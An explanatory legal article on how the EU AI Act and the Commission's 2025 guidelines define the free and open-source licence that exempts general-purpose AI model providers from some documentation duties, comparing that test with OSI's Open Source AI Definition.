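# How the EU AI Act defines a free and open-source AI licence

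## What the open-source exemption is and where the definition sits

The EU AI Act, formally Regulation (EU) 2024/1689, is the European Union's general law on artificial intelligence. The European Parliament and the Council of the EU adopted it in June 2024, and it entered into force on 1 August 2024. Most of its rules concern AI systems, which are finished applications such as a chatbot or a program that ranks job applicants. Chapter V concerns the models inside them. A working model consists of an architecture, which is the design of the network, and weights, which are the numbers learned in training. Anyone who has both can run the model, alter it and pass it on without the developer's help, and many developers publish both for download. The Act exempts some of these developers from part of its paperwork if they release the model under a "free and open-source licence". The scope of this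 open-source exemption depends on what that phrase means.

Chapter V covers general-purpose AI models, which can perform many different tasks and be built into many systems. The European Commission, the EU's executive, enforces the chapter through its AI Office. Under the Commission's *Guidelines on the scope of the obligations for general-purpose AI models* (July 2025), hereafter the guidelines, a model should normally count as general-purpose if its training took more than 10^23 floating-point operations (single steps of arithmetic) and it can generate text or speech, or generate images or video from a text prompt. Training a model with about a billion parameters on a large body of data typically takes that many operations. The threshold is only indicative. A model that does nothing well except transcribe speech falls outside the chapter, even if its training took ten times as many operations.

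The duties fall on the provider, who is whoever develops a model, or has one developed, and places it on the EU market. The Act counts free supply in the course of a commercial activity as supply. Under the guidelines, a developer who uploads a model to a public repository for the first time has placed it on the market, and the developer is the provider, not the company that hosts the repository. The duties apply wherever the provider is established, according to the text of Article 2 in Osborne Clarke's *AI Act Redline Digital Omnibus on AI* (2026). As a rule of thumb, the Commission treats someone who adapts another developer's open model as a provider only if the adaptation took more than a third of the computation that went into the original. In 2025 it thought that few adaptations would reach that level.

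### What the exemption lifts and what it leaves

Article 53(1) imposes four duties on providers of general-purpose AI models, and Article 54 adds a fifth for providers outside the EU. The open-source exemption removes three of these five duties.

Article 53(1)(a), as given in the European Commission's *Article 53*, requires a provider to keep technical documentation on how it trained and tested the model and what its evaluations found, and to give this to the AI Office or a national authority on request. Article 53(1)(b) requires separate documentation for downstream developers, the firms that build the model into their own systems, so that they can understand what the model can and cannot do and meet their own obligations under the Act. Article 54 requires a provider established outside the EU to appoint an authorised representative inside it before releasing the model, so that the AI Office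 has a contact there. A provider that qualifies for the exemption has none of these obligations. The exemption therefore gives slightly more relief to providers outside the EU, since those established inside it don't need a representative anyway.

Two duties still apply to providers covered by the exemption. Article 53(1)(c) requires a policy for complying with EU copyright law, and in particular for identifying and respecting the reservations rightholders use to keep their works out of text and data mining. Article 53(1)(d) requires a public summary of the content used for training, based on a template from the AI Office.

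The European Commission's *Recital 104* reproduces the numbered paragraph of the Act's preamble in which Parliament and the Council explained the difference. They reasoned that an open release does not necessarily reveal much about the training data or about how the provider complied with copyright law. They saw the documentation duties differently, because a provider who publishes the weights, the architecture and information on usage has already made the model itself highly transparent.

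That reasoning applies better to the downstream documentation than to the file for the authorities. A firm that has the weights and instructions for using them can test the model for itself. But the authorities' file covers the training process and test results, and Article 53(2), which grants the exemption, does not require providers to publish either. Exempt providers must still cooperate with the authorities under Article 53(3), and the Commission can request information under Article 91, but these providers do not need to have the file ready when asked.

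### Why models with systemic risk get no relief

The Act classifies the most capable general-purpose models as models with systemic risk, and their providers cannot use the exemption. Article 51(2) presumes that a model belongs in this category if its training used more than 10^25 operations in total. That is a hundred times the Commission's indicative threshold for a general-purpose model, so the exemption matters mainly for models between the two thresholds.

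The 10^25 threshold does not by itself settle whether a model is classified as presenting systemic risk. A provider whose model crosses it must notify the Commission within two weeks, and may argue at the same time that the model exceptionally presents no such risk. The provider bears the burden of proof, and under the guidelines it cannot rely on safety measures that it has taken or plans to take. If the Commission accepts the argument, the model leaves the category and should no longer be barred from the exemption. The Commission can also designate a model below 10^25 if its capabilities or impact are equivalent to those of the most advanced models, so an openly released model can lose the exemption without crossing the threshold.

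The legislators wrote in Recital 104 only that transparency and an open licence are not sufficient grounds to excuse a model with systemic risk. Part of their reasoning can be inferred. Providers of these models must also evaluate them, mitigate the risks, report serious incidents and maintain adequate cybersecurity. Publishing the weights fulfils none of these duties and makes some of them harder, since a developer cannot recall a file that thousands of people have copied. It is less clear why these providers must also write the documentation for downstream developers. If published weights can substitute for it when a model is trained with 10^24 operations, they can presumably do so at 10^26. The legislators may have wanted fuller records where more was at stake, but they did not say so.

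### The separate exclusion for open-source systems

The exemption is easily confused with Article 2(12), which concerns AI systems rather than models. The model exemption lifts three duties, while under Article 2(12), as quoted in Mishcon de Reya's *Article 2*, the whole Regulation "does not apply to AI systems released under free and open-source licences", subject to exceptions. The Act still applies to an open-source system if someone places it on the market or puts it into service as a high-risk system, a class that includes many uses in areas such as employment and medical devices. It also applies if the system falls under Article 5, which bans certain practices, or Article 50, which requires providers to tell people that they are dealing with an AI and to mark synthetic content.

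In *The EU AI Act* (2024), the law firm Orrick calls the exclusion surprisingly limited, which seems right. Whatever the licence, the Act imposes few duties in relation to a system that is neither high-risk nor covered by Articles 5 or 50. The main one is to support AI literacy among staff.

Suppose a company publishes a general-purpose model and a chat application built on it, each under an open licence. The application falls under Article 50, so Article 2(12) does not exclude it from the Act. The model falls under Chapter V, where the company can claim the exemption if it meets the conditions. The duties for a model still apply when its provider builds it into its own system.

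Linux Foundation Europe's *What Open Source Developers Need to Know about the EU AI Act* (2025) counts four open-source provisions: Articles 2(12), 53(2), 54(6) and 25(4). Article 25(4) requires suppliers to the makers of high-risk systems to agree in writing what information and technical help they will give, unless they offer their tools or components to the public under a free and open-source licence. This exception expressly excludes general-purpose AI models.

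### Where the definition is written

Article 53(2) reserves the exemption for models released under a free and open-source licence that lets people access, use, modify and distribute the model. The parameters, including the weights, must also be public, together with information on the model's architecture and usage. Article 54(6) uses the same wording for the exemption from appointing an authorised representative. Nothing else in the binding text defines the licence. Article 3, which lists the Act's definitions, has no entry for it, and Articles 53 and 54 do not specify whether a licence may require credit for the author, forbid certain uses or involve a fee.

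Recitals 102 and 103 fill most of the gap. Recital 102, whose opening is reproduced in Mishcon de Reya's *Recital 102*, describes a licence that lets people openly share the material and "freely access, use, modify and redistribute" it, including modified versions. The licence may require credit to the original provider and the same or comparable terms for onward distribution. Under Recital 103, a component that its supplier charges for or otherwise monetises should not benefit from the open-source exceptions. Recital 104 explains which duties no longer apply once a licence passes the test, which remain, and why systemic risk overrides the licence, but it adds nothing to the test itself. Section 4 of the guidelines turns the recitals into practical conditions on the licence, the published information and the absence of monetisation.

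### How far the recitals and the guidelines bind

So most of the definition is in texts that are not binding on their own. In *Nilsson* (C-162/97), in 1998, the Court of Justice of the European Union held that the preamble to an EU act has no binding legal force and that nobody can rely on it to depart from the act's provisions. In *Deutsches Milch-Kontor* (C-136/04), in 2005, it added that a preamble cannot justify an interpretation clearly contrary to a provision's wording. Recitals still matter within those limits, because authorities and courts read the articles in light of them, according to the independent guide *The 47 recitals of the Digital Omnibus on AI*.

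Recital 102 easily passes this test because it explains a phrase that the articles use but don't define. Recital 103 is easier to challenge. Article 53(2) contains no rule about payment unless "free" means free of charge, and programmers have long used "free software" to mean software that people are free to run and change, whatever they paid for it. A provider who sold copies of a model under an otherwise open licence could argue that the recital adds a condition to the article. The Commission could reply that the recital only clarifies which sense of "free" the legislators meant. The Commission's argument is probably stronger because its reading fits the wording, but only the Court can decide the point authoritatively.

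The guidelines rank lower still. They set out the European Commission's own interpretation, and the legislators did not vote on them. The Commission acknowledges in them that they do not bind providers and that each case needs its own assessment. It can also amend or withdraw them. They still carry considerable weight in practice, because only the Commission enforces Chapter V and it has announced that it will base its enforcement on them. A provider that disagrees with the guidelines can ignore them, but may then have to defend its view in court against a Commission decision.

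### Dates, fines and the 2026 amendments

The duties take effect in stages, set out in the European Commission's *Guidelines for providers of general-purpose AI models*. They have applied since 2 August 2025 to models placed on the market after that date. The Commission's enforcement powers took effect on 2 August 2026, as Euronews' *EU rules on AI models become enforceable. What's going to change?* (2026) reported. Providers of models already on the market on 2 August 2025 have until 2 August 2027 to comply. They do not have to retrain a model if that is impossible or would take disproportionate effort, but they must disclose and justify the resulting gaps in their copyright policy and training summary.

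As of December 2026, a provider who released a model in the past sixteen months and wrongly relied on the exemption can face enforcement. Providers of older models have another eight months to prepare the required documentation. The fine can reach 3% of worldwide annual turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher. The Commission can also evaluate a model, order measures to reduce its risks and have it recalled from the market.

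The Act's first large revision, the European Union's *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744* (2026), known as the Digital Omnibus on AI, entered into force on 27 July 2026, a week before those powers began. It postponed the main rules for high-risk systems to December 2027 and August 2028. It did not change Articles 2(12), 51, 53 and 54, which means the wording of the exemption and the 10^25 threshold remain the same. The Commission can still adjust the threshold under Article 51(3) without new legislation. The Omnibus restated Article 25(4) with its open-source exception intact and made breaches of that paragraph punishable by fines, so component suppliers have more reason to care whether their licence qualifies.

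One amendment indirectly narrows the exemption for open-source systems. Since 2 December 2026, Article 5 has also banned AI systems that generate sexual images of identifiable people without their consent, or child sexual abuse material. The ban covers even a system not intended for this purpose if such output is foreseeable and reproducible and the provider has not built in reasonable safeguards. Article 2(12) does not exempt systems that fall under Article 5, so an open-source image generator without such safeguards is now subject to the Act, whatever its licence. In the Omnibus's recitals, the legislators made one allowance for open-source releases. When people get round the safeguards, the corrections expected of a provider depend partly on how it distributed the system.

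## The three conditions: a free licence, published information and no monetisation

A provider that claims the exemption must release the model under a free licence, publish information about it and not monetise it. Articles 53(2) and 54(6) set out the first two conditions, while the third appears only in Recital 103.

### Recital 102 on the licence

The first sentence of Recital 102, which ai-act-law.eu's *Recital 102 Transparency obligations for general-purpose AI models under open-source license* gives in full, covers software and data, including models. It lists the same four rights as Article 53(2) and extends redistribution to modified versions, which the article does not mention. It also gives an economic reason for favouring open releases: they can help research and innovation and bring growth to the EU economy.

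Under the middle sentence, a model with such a licence should count as highly transparent if its parameters and the information on its architecture and usage are public. Article 53(2) makes publishing them a separate condition, so a suitable licence alone is not enough.

Under the last sentence, a licence is free and open-source "also when" it lets people run, copy, distribute, study, change and improve the material only if they credit the original provider and keep identical or comparable terms of distribution. Giving credit is called attribution, and copyleft is the requirement to distribute modified versions under the same or compatible terms. The word "also" means that a licence may include these requirements but does not need them.

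Both requirements were common in open-source software long before the Act, and neither stops anyone from running or altering a model. The Linux kernel, for example, has a copyleft licence, so a definition that excluded copyleft would have excluded some of the best-known open-source software.

### What access, use, modification and distribution mean

Under paragraph 78 of the European Commission's guidelines, a licence that lacks any of the four rights does not qualify, whatever else it permits.

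Access means that anyone can obtain the model without payment or other restrictions. The provider may still take reasonable safety and security measures, such as verifying users, if these do not unfairly discriminate, for example by country of origin. The guidelines do not address cases where a provider's government forbids exports to certain countries.

Use means the provider guarantees not to invoke its intellectual property rights to restrict what people do with the model or to charge them for it. Modification means anyone may alter the model without payment or other restrictions. Distribution means anyone who has the model may pass it on, under limited conditions such as crediting the authors and keeping their copyright notice.

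A copyleft licence can qualify as free and open-source. Under paragraph 82, recipients should be able to modify the model and release the result under different terms, including proprietary ones, which copyleft forbids. But this freedom is subject to the restrictions that paragraph 80 accepts, and copyleft is one of them. The law firm Slaughter and May's *What do the open source exemptions for GPAI models mean for you?* also takes the view that a licence qualifies whether it lets others make their modified versions proprietary or requires them to keep the same terms. This must be right, since Recital 102 expressly accepts comparable terms.

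Paragraph 83 gives four examples of restrictions that disqualify a licence:

- a limit to non-commercial or research-only use
- a ban on distributing the model or its components
- a restriction that depends on the number of users, such as a further licence above a certain number of monthly active users
- a requirement to obtain a separate commercial licence for specific uses

The Commission set no minimum size for the user threshold, so even a limit that only a handful of companies could reach would disqualify the licence.

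### Whether a licence may forbid dangerous uses

Paragraphs 80 and 84 appear to contradict each other. Under paragraph 80, the licence should allow use "without any restrictions" apart from attribution and copyleft, but paragraph 84 allows licensors to add specific, safety-oriented terms where using the model would pose a significant risk to public safety, security or fundamental rights. A ban on using the model to design pathogens is neither an attribution term nor a copyleft term, so paragraph 80 alone would disqualify a licence that included one.

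The mismatch may have arisen because the Commission added the safety allowance late and left paragraph 80 unchanged. Orrick's *EU Commission* (2025) compares the guidelines with the Commission's earlier consultation working paper and identifies the allowance as a feature of the final text.

The better reading is that paragraph 80 states the rule and paragraph 84 an exception. Paragraph 84 starts from the principle that the licence must generally permit use for any purpose, and the exception it allows would have no effect if paragraph 80 were absolute.

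The exception covers only restrictions that are proportionate to the risk and rest on objective, non-discriminatory criteria that do not unfairly target particular users. A ban on using the model to attack power grids would probably qualify, but a ban on "harmful or objectionable" use is vague, and a ban on use by the provider's competitors has nothing to do with safety. The guidelines contain no examples of acceptable clauses, so a provider with a long list of forbidden uses has to judge each one separately. A single excessive restriction could presumably lose it the exemption, because the licence would no longer grant the full right of use.

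A provider that relies on paragraph 84 is safer with the Commission than in court. Recital 102 mentions attribution and comparable distribution terms but not safety restrictions. The Open Source Initiative, which maintains the best-known definition of open-source software, rejects limits on what the software can be used for. If judges gave "free and open-source licence" its established meaning among programmers, they might find the Commission too generous.

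### What the provider must publish

Under paragraph 91, the provider must publish the weights and the information on architecture and usage in a format and level of detail that let people access, use, modify and distribute the model. Weights that only the provider's own software could read would presumably not meet this requirement.

The European Commission gives the most detail on the information about usage. The provider must at least describe the model's input and output types, capabilities and limitations. It should also explain what a developer needs to build the model into an AI system, such as instructions, infrastructure and tools, and may have to include suitable settings for the intended uses. The guidelines don't list what the provider must publish about the architecture, so the general standard in paragraph 91 applies.

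The information that providers must publish to qualify for the exemption does not include training data or training code. Outsiders can run an exempt model and train it further, but without them they may be unable to rebuild it from scratch or check exactly what it learned from. Exempt providers must still publish a summary of the training content, but this supplies only some of the missing information.

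Exempt providers still publish much of the information that would go in the documentation they no longer have to write. According to the European Commission's FAQ on the guidelines, the documentation for downstream developers covers the model's intended tasks, acceptable use policies, technical specifications and integration requirements. It also covers the type and origin of the training, testing and validation data and how the provider curated them. When a provider is exempt, downstream developers mainly lose this information about data.

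Some publishers may be claiming the exemption without meeting this condition. *Studying AI Act Mentions* (2026), which examines references to the Act on the model-sharing site Hugging Face, suggests that many publishers may report nothing about compliance because they believe the exemption covers them. It cites work by Liang and colleagues, who found that fewer than half of the models on the site had a model card, the document that describes a model's uses and limits. A provider who publishes neither a card nor equivalent information elsewhere cannot satisfy paragraph 92. But this is weak evidence of how many providers are breaking the law, since many models on the site are too small, or too lightly adapted from someone else's, to fall under Chapter V. *Studying AI Act Mentions* also overstates the condition, which does not require information about the model's training.

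### What counts as monetisation

Under Recital 103, reproduced in Mishcon de Reya's *Recital 103*, AI components that are "provided against a price or otherwise monetised" do not qualify for the open-source exceptions. Monetisation includes providing technical support or other services related to the component, including through a software platform. It also includes using personal data for anything except improving the software's security, compatibility or interoperability. Transactions between microenterprises are exempt from the rule, and placing a component in an open repository does not in itself count as monetisation.

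The part about support was alarming because many companies earn their income by selling support for software they give away. *On the modification and revocation of open source licences* (2024) found that the wording created uncertainty about the common understanding of "open source". In March 2024, Daniel Castro, writing for the Center for Data Innovation, a think tank, argued in *The EU’s AI Act Creates Regulatory Complexity for Open-Source AI* that a company would lose the exemption if it sold technical support for its open model or covered its costs with targeted advertising. He was discussing AI other than general-purpose models, but Recital 103 covers both, and on a literal reading of it he was right about support.

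In July 2025 the European Commission adopted a milder reading, which turns on whether people can get and use the model without paying. Paragraph 86 treats four arrangements as monetisation:

- free academic use combined with a charge for commercial use or for use above a certain scale
- payment for support or other services so closely tied to the model or its security that it would not work or be accessible without them
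- a requirement to buy support, training or maintenance in order to get access
- hosting the model only on the provider's own platform, where users must pay or see paid advertisements

Paragraph 88 of the guidelines, by contrast, allows a provider to sell optional services and support, such as premium versions with advanced features, update systems, extensions and plug-ins, as long as the model itself remains free and open. Castro's objection therefore still applies to compulsory support but not to optional support. It also still has some merit on advertising, although the guidelines' example concerns only a model available solely on the provider's own site. Makers of other open-source components have no equivalent assurance, because the guidelines cover only general-purpose models.

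The Commission's guidelines are stricter on personal data than the Act. When people can get or use a model only if the provider processes their personal data, paragraph 87 treats this like monetisation unless the processing serves only the model's security and brings no commercial or financial gain. Recital 103 of the Act also permits processing to improve compatibility and interoperability, and the Commission did not explain why it left these purposes out. A provider that required error reports containing personal data, and used them only to make its model run on more kinds of hardware, could cite the recital against the guidelines.

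The exception for microenterprises applies only if both parties to the transaction qualify. Under the EU's usual definition, a microenterprise has fewer than ten staff and an annual turnover or balance sheet of no more than €2 million. A four-person firm could sell its model to another microenterprise, but a sale to a hospital would count as monetisation. The guidelines do not cover a provider with both kinds of customer. Since the exemption applies to the provider of a model and not to individual sales, one larger customer would probably end it.

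### Whether the monetisation condition binds

A provider who monetises an openly licensed model could argue, as noted earlier, that Recital 103 adds a condition to Article 53(2). The full argument has four premises:

1. Article 53(2) sets the conditions for the exemption, which concern the licence, the published information and systemic risk.
2. It contains no rule about how the provider earns money, unless "free" means free of charge.
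3. In "free and open-source licence", the word refers to what people may do with the model, not to its price.
4. A recital cannot add a condition that the articles lack.

If all four premises hold, the provider keeps the exemption whatever it charges for. Recital 104 gives the argument some support. In the European Commission's published text, providers should get relief if they meet the licence and publication conditions, with no mention of monetisation. The exemption's purpose also supports the argument, because published weights are just as transparent when their provider earns money from them.

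The Commission would dispute the third premise on the ground that the recital only interprets "free". It could point to the words "for the purposes of this Regulation" in Recital 103, and add that EU courts generally read exceptions narrowly. The French version of Article 53(2) is a difficulty for this reply, because it has "licence libre et ouverte", and "libre" means free as in freedom, not free of charge. All language versions of an EU law have equal authority.

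The reply is strongest where the provider charges for the rights themselves. A licence that requires payment for commercial use does not freely allow use, and under paragraphs 79 to 81 of the guidelines it would fail the licence test even without Recital 103. The same is true of compulsory support contracts, which make users pay for access. But a provider can run advertising or make commercial use of personal data without mentioning either in the licence. In those cases the Commission would be relying almost entirely on the recital, so a challenge would be most likely to succeed.

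The Commission has since restated its position without offering new arguments. Future of Life Institute's *The EU AI Act Newsletter #103* (2026) reported that the AI Office had published an FAQ on general-purpose models that covers open-source releases. In its online FAQ on the Act, the Commission says the licence must allow access, use, modification and distribution "without monetisation", and refers readers to Section 4 of the guidelines. It therefore treats the absence of monetisation as part of the licence condition, and would need to defend that reading in court.

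### A worked example

Suppose Corvin, an invented company in Lyon with 40 employees, trains a language model with three billion parameters, using 4 × 10^23 operations. It uploads the weights to a public repository under Apache 2.0, a licence that lets anyone use, change and redistribute the material, even commercially, if they keep the required notices. It also publishes a description of the architecture and a guide to the model's inputs, outputs, capabilities, limitations and installation. Corvin makes its money by selling access to the model on its own servers and by selling a premium version with extra tools.

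Corvin qualifies. Its licence grants all four rights, and the published information covers what the guidelines require. Nobody has to buy the hosted service, since anyone can download the model and run it elsewhere. Paragraph 88 also expressly allows premium versions.

It is less clear whether Corvin must document the premium version. The European Commission's FAQ treats all versions a provider develops from the same large pre-training run as one model. If the premium version comes from the same run, Corvin could argue that the exemption covers it too. But if its weights are not public, the reason for the exemption does not apply to it, so Corvin would be wise to prepare the documentation.

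Each row below changes one fact about Corvin's original release and leaves the others alone.

| Change | Still exempt? | Reason |
|---|---|---|
| Corvin uses a copyleft licence instead of Apache 2.0 | Yes | Recital 102 and paragraph 80 accept comparable terms |
| It verifies users before download and uses their data only for security | Yes, if the checks are reasonable and fair | Paragraphs 79 and 87 |
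| It forbids use of the model to design biological weapons | Probably | Paragraph 84 accepts proportionate safety restrictions |
| It requires an email address before download and sends advertising to it | No | Paragraph 87 treats this like monetisation |
| It removes the usage guide and publishes no substitute | No | Article 53(2) requires information on usage |
| It requires companies with over a million monthly users to buy a licence | No | Paragraphs 83 and 86 rule out charges based on scale |
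| It withdraws the download and offers the model only on its own website, with advertisements | No | The weights are no longer public, and paragraph 86 treats the advertising as monetisation |

Security updates are harder to classify. Suppose Corvin gives security fixes only to paying customers. Paragraph 88 allows paid update systems, but under paragraph 86, payment for security services counts as monetisation if the model would not work or be accessible without those services. The downloaded model still runs without the fixes, so Corvin probably keeps the exemption. Corvin would lose the exemption if it designed the model's software to stop working after a year unless the user bought an update.

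## How the test differs from the Open Source AI Definition

Corvin's original release qualifies for the exemption, but the Open Source Initiative (OSI) would not call it open-source AI. The OSI is a non-profit that approves licences that meet its 1998 definition of open-source software. In October 2024, four months after the EU adopted the Act, the OSI's board approved version 1.0 of the Open Source AI Definition (OSAID). More than 100 people from 27 countries worked on it, according to the OSI's *Report from OSS EU 2025 and AI_dev* (2025). The Act does not refer to OSAID, which has no legal force.

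### What OSAID requires

The Open Source Initiative starts from four freedoms. Anyone may use an open-source AI system for any purpose without asking permission, study how it works and inspect its components, modify it for any purpose, and share it with or without changes. To do this, people need the system in the form that developers would prefer for modifying it. For ordinary software, that is the source code. For a machine-learning system, OSAID lists three elements:

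- data information, detailed enough that "a skilled person can build a substantially equivalent system"
- the complete source code used to train and run the system, including the code that processed and filtered the data
- the parameters, such as the weights

The developer must release all three under OSI-approved terms or licences, which may be copyleft. The same requirements apply to a model or a set of weights on its own, so a developer cannot avoid them by applying the label only to the weights.

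OSAID requires the developer to describe all the training data, including its origin, selection, labelling and filtering, but not to release it. The developer must also list the data that is publicly available or obtainable from third parties, even for a fee, and say where to get it. For data that nobody can share, the description is enough. Judging by the wording, it also seems to be enough for data that the developer could share but prefers to keep.

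The Open Source Initiative (OSI) is stricter in its own summaries. *The Open Source AI Definition 1.0* includes all legally shareable training data among the required components, and the 2025 report allows information in place of data only when the data can't be distributed. The added strictness has made little difference so far. Jordan Maris, OSI's EU policy analyst, wrote in the forum thread on OSI's *Ensuring Open Source AI thrives under the EU's new AI rules* that he knew of no compliant system that withheld its dataset.

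OSI had legal reasons for not requiring developers to release their training data. Patients may let a developer train on their records but not publish them, and EU copyright law allows some training on protected works but not their redistribution. Maris also pointed out that if full release were compulsory, one copyrighted image found in a dataset could make every model trained on it proprietary.

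Many open-source developers were not persuaded. FOSS Force's *Avoid OSAID* (2025) lists the lack of an open-data requirement among the main complaints, and reports that two prominent critics, Amanda Brock and Bruce Perens, still opposed the definition after a year. Others find it too demanding. Slides from the OSPO Alliance (2025) record the objection that developers have made thousands of derivatives of Meta's Llama models without the training code, and that none of the top commercial releases fits the definition.

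The second objection is close to the reasoning behind the Act. The Open Source Initiative argues in *The AI Era Arcs Toward Openness* (2026) that without data or code, users inherit the original developer's choices and may be unable to fully audit or secure the model.

### The two tests compared

The column for the Act includes the conditions that the Commission derives from the recitals.

| | The Act's test | OSAID 1.0 |
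|---|---|---|
| Rights granted | Access, use, modify, distribute | Use, study, modify, share |
| Weights | Must be public | Must be available under OSI-approved terms |
| Architecture | Information about it must be public | Source code must be available |
| Training code | Not required | Complete code required |
| Training data | No condition, though all providers must publish a summary | Enough information to build a substantially equivalent system |
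| Use restrictions | None, except proportionate safety terms | None |
| Charging money | Generally disqualifies the model | No express rule |
| Who decides | The Commission, subject to the EU courts | OSI, which sets the definition and approves the terms |

OSI's approval of a licence does not settle whether a model meets OSAID. Open Future's *The Open Source AI Definition is a step forward in defining openness* points out that someone also has to check the individual system.

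A model can pass either test and fail the other. Corvin's original release passes the Act's test but fails the Open Source AI Definition, because Corvin publishes neither the training code nor adequate information about the training data.

Suppose Corvin publishes everything that OSAID requires, under approved terms, but charges €500 for a download. The release fails the Act's test because people must pay for access. It probably passes OSAID, which takes its freedoms from the Free Software Definition, and that definition lets people sell copies. However, the Open Source Initiative describes open-source AI as "made freely available", which could mean free of charge. Few companies would try this, since the first buyer could legally put the whole package online for free.

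Releases like Corvin's original one are much more common. For *The G7 on Open Source vs Open Weights*, from mid-2026, the analyst firm RedMonk examined 40 models with downloadable weights. Twenty had an OSI-approved licence and the rest had a restricted one, but none came with the full training code. So up to 20 could meet the Act's licence condition, but none met OSAID. RedMonk found that OLMo, from the research institute AI2, and Pythia, from the research group EleutherAI, came with data, code and weights, but left them out of the sample because they were not competitive with the others.

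### Limits on use and the Code of Practice

OSI rejects limits on use for both software and AI. Rule 6 of its software definition bars licences from discriminating against "fields of endeavor", and OSAID's first freedom is to use the system for any purpose. A licence that forbids using the system to design biological weapons could therefore satisfy the Commission under the safety exception in its guidelines but still fail OSAID.

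In OSI's 2025 report, Maris argued that limits on commercial use or user numbers contradict the reason for the exemption, because legislators expected open releases to support research, innovation and growth. This is a good argument against commercial limits, which the Commission's guidelines also reject. It is weaker against a ban on weapons design, which does little to hinder research or growth.

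OSI also argues that people who run a model on their own computers can ignore a list of forbidden uses, and that those who pass the model on can remove the list. Maris added that licences don't need to repeat restrictions already in the law. He is probably right about criminals, but companies tend to obey licence terms because they can be sued, so a restriction may still influence them.

The issue became urgent when independent experts drafted the General-Purpose AI Code of Practice, which providers can voluntarily follow to show that they comply with Chapter V. The early drafts required an acceptable use policy, a list of forbidden uses that binds users. The Open Source Initiative (OSI) thought this would force developers to choose between the Code and an open-source licence. OSI objected to the first draft and saw no improvement in the second, so it wrote to the chairs with like-minded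 organisations. The third draft, published on 11 March 2025, made the policies optional for all providers.

OpenForum Europe, a think tank that works on open technology, identified the changes in the text. On the transparency form, a provider could now answer "none exists" for its acceptable use policy. In the copyright chapter, the drafters exempted models with a free and open-source licence from a measure that would have required restrictions on use. The copyright change mattered more to providers covered by the exemption, because they must still have a copyright policy but do not have to provide the documentation. Under the final Code, published in July 2025, open-source providers are expected only to warn users in the model's documentation that copyright-infringing uses are prohibited.

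### The open-washing criticism

Open-washing means presenting a release as more open than it is. In *Rethinking open source generative AI* (2024), Andreas Liesenfeld and Mark Dingemanse assessed more than 45 generative AI systems on 14 dimensions of openness, including data, documentation and licensing. They found that many systems described as open source offered open weights at best, and that many providers withheld information about training data. They warned against calling a model open because of one feature, such as its licence, and thought the Act's special treatment of open source would encourage open-washing.

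inno3's *Open source and AI* makes a similar criticism. The French consultancy calls the Act's definition minimalist, because it guarantees neither access to the training data nor a practical way to replicate the model. It also objects to supposedly open models whose licences restrict use. The guidelines have largely met the objection about licences, since most such restrictions now disqualify a model, but not the one about data.

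Under the Act, exempt providers must still publish the training summary and have a copyright policy, but so must providers of closed models. An exempt provider therefore need not reveal more about its data than a closed competitor. The summary is meant mainly to help copyright holders and others enforce their rights, and nobody could rebuild a model from it.

Still, the exemption is a weak incentive for open-washing. A provider must give its model away to qualify, and hardly any company would do that with a valuable model just to avoid some paperwork. The larger risk is that a provider will advertise its model as open source under EU law while disclosing very little about how the model was trained.

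Dingemanse doubted that OSAID would prevent this. He argued in OSI's forum that the categories of private data and data obtainable for a fee left "a lot of wiggle room for bad-faith compliance". He also thought OSAID's requirement for sufficient detail was as vague as the Act's. The AI Office has since made the Act's requirement more precise by publishing a template for the summary, while OSAID still relies on the judgement of a skilled person.

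Maris, who wrote that he had been responsible for creating the Act's open-source exemption when he worked for the EU, defended OSAID as the best available way to fight open-washing. Lawmakers had told him they worried about privacy and copyright in training data. According to Maris, a large technology company had offered them an easy way out by proposing to treat open weights as open source. He argued that waiting for a perfect definition would have let one or two companies decide what counts as open source. On data and code, the exemption he helped create is closer to the company's proposal than to OSAID.

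### Whether a strict or a loose definition would be worse

De Gregorio (2025), in *Mitigating Cyber Risk in the Age of Open-Weight LLMs*, sees problems with both a strict and a loose reading of the Act's definition. Under a strict reading, which he equates with OSI's definition, most open-weight models would lose the exemption and face the full duties for models with systemic risk, which might discourage developers from releasing them. Under a loose reading that covers any open-weight model, dangerous models might escape scrutiny.

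He is right that OSAID would exclude most open-weight models, but for the wrong reason. He says it requires release of the training data, but missing training code is enough to exclude all 40 models in RedMonk's sample. He is also wrong about the consequences. A provider that loses the exemption has more paperwork but does not take on the systemic-risk duties, which depend on the model's capabilities and training compute. A strict reading would therefore discourage releases much less than he fears.

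Models with systemic risk cannot use the exemption under any licence, which also reduces the danger De Gregorio sees in a loose reading. But some risky models may fall below the threshold of 10^25 operations. His main example is DeepSeek-R1, a Chinese open-weight model that scored over 90% on a multiple-choice test of knowledge useful for cyberattacks. DeepSeek built it on a model with 37 billion active parameters, which it had trained on 14.8 trillion tokens (words or parts of words). At the usual estimate of six operations per active parameter per token, that training took about 3.3 × 10^24 operations, a third of the threshold.

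A stricter definition of open source would do little about such a model. Without the exemption, DeepSeek would have to give the authorities a technical file, but it would have to reduce the risk of cyberattacks only if the Commission designated the model as one with systemic risk. De Gregorio also recommends adjusting compute thresholds based on what models can do in tests, which would address the danger more directly.

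The Commission published its guidelines after his paper and adopted neither of his readings. The guidelines are fairly strict about the licence but require little disclosure about training.

### The revision of OSAID

OSI has been considering changes to OSAID since at least 2025. According to the conference programme, the All Things Open session *12 Months After OSAID v.1* (2025) would include an update on recommendations to OSI's board for a new version. In 2026 OSI set up a two-year fellowship with Duke University, with the researcher Gabriel Toscano as its first fellow. The fellowship's workshops will consider "potential updates or revisions", according to the Open Source Initiative's *Open Source AI Fellowship Announced at UN Open Source Week*. OSI also concluded from the feedback on OSAID that it needed a broader programme on open-source AI.

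One possible direction is visible in a document that OSI helped to draft for the G7, a group of large advanced economies. On 29 May 2026 the group's digital ministers approved a non-binding vision on AI openness. In it the G7 sorts open releases into four tiers, all free of charge:

- Open Source AI with Open Data includes the weights, all the code and the full training data.
- Open Source AI may leave out training data only where sharing it is legally or technically impossible, and must then include information about what is missing.
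- Open Weights AI includes the weights and the code to run them, under an open-source licence.
- Weights Available AI includes the same material under a licence that restricts use.

As the Open Source Initiative (2026) acknowledged, the second tier allows fewer exceptions for training data than the Open Source AI Definition, but requires information about the data only when data is missing. The kind of model that the Act exempts is closest to the third tier. If its licence banned use for weapons design, the model would move to the fourth tier, even if the Commission accepted the ban.

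The ministers also wrote that openness "is not binary". Nine months earlier, OSI's then executive director, Stefano Maffulli, had described open source as a threshold that a system either meets or does not. RedMonk read the document as an implicit rejection of existing definitions and suggested that "open weights" would become the usual term.

The Open Source Initiative (OSI) continued the discussion in the autumn at small meetings it calls salons. Its *Open Source AI Salons* (2026) announced one in Raleigh on 21 October and another in Barcelona on 27 October, with OSAID's future on the agenda. Participants may repeat what they heard but not reveal who said it. Version 1.0 of OSAID was still current in November.

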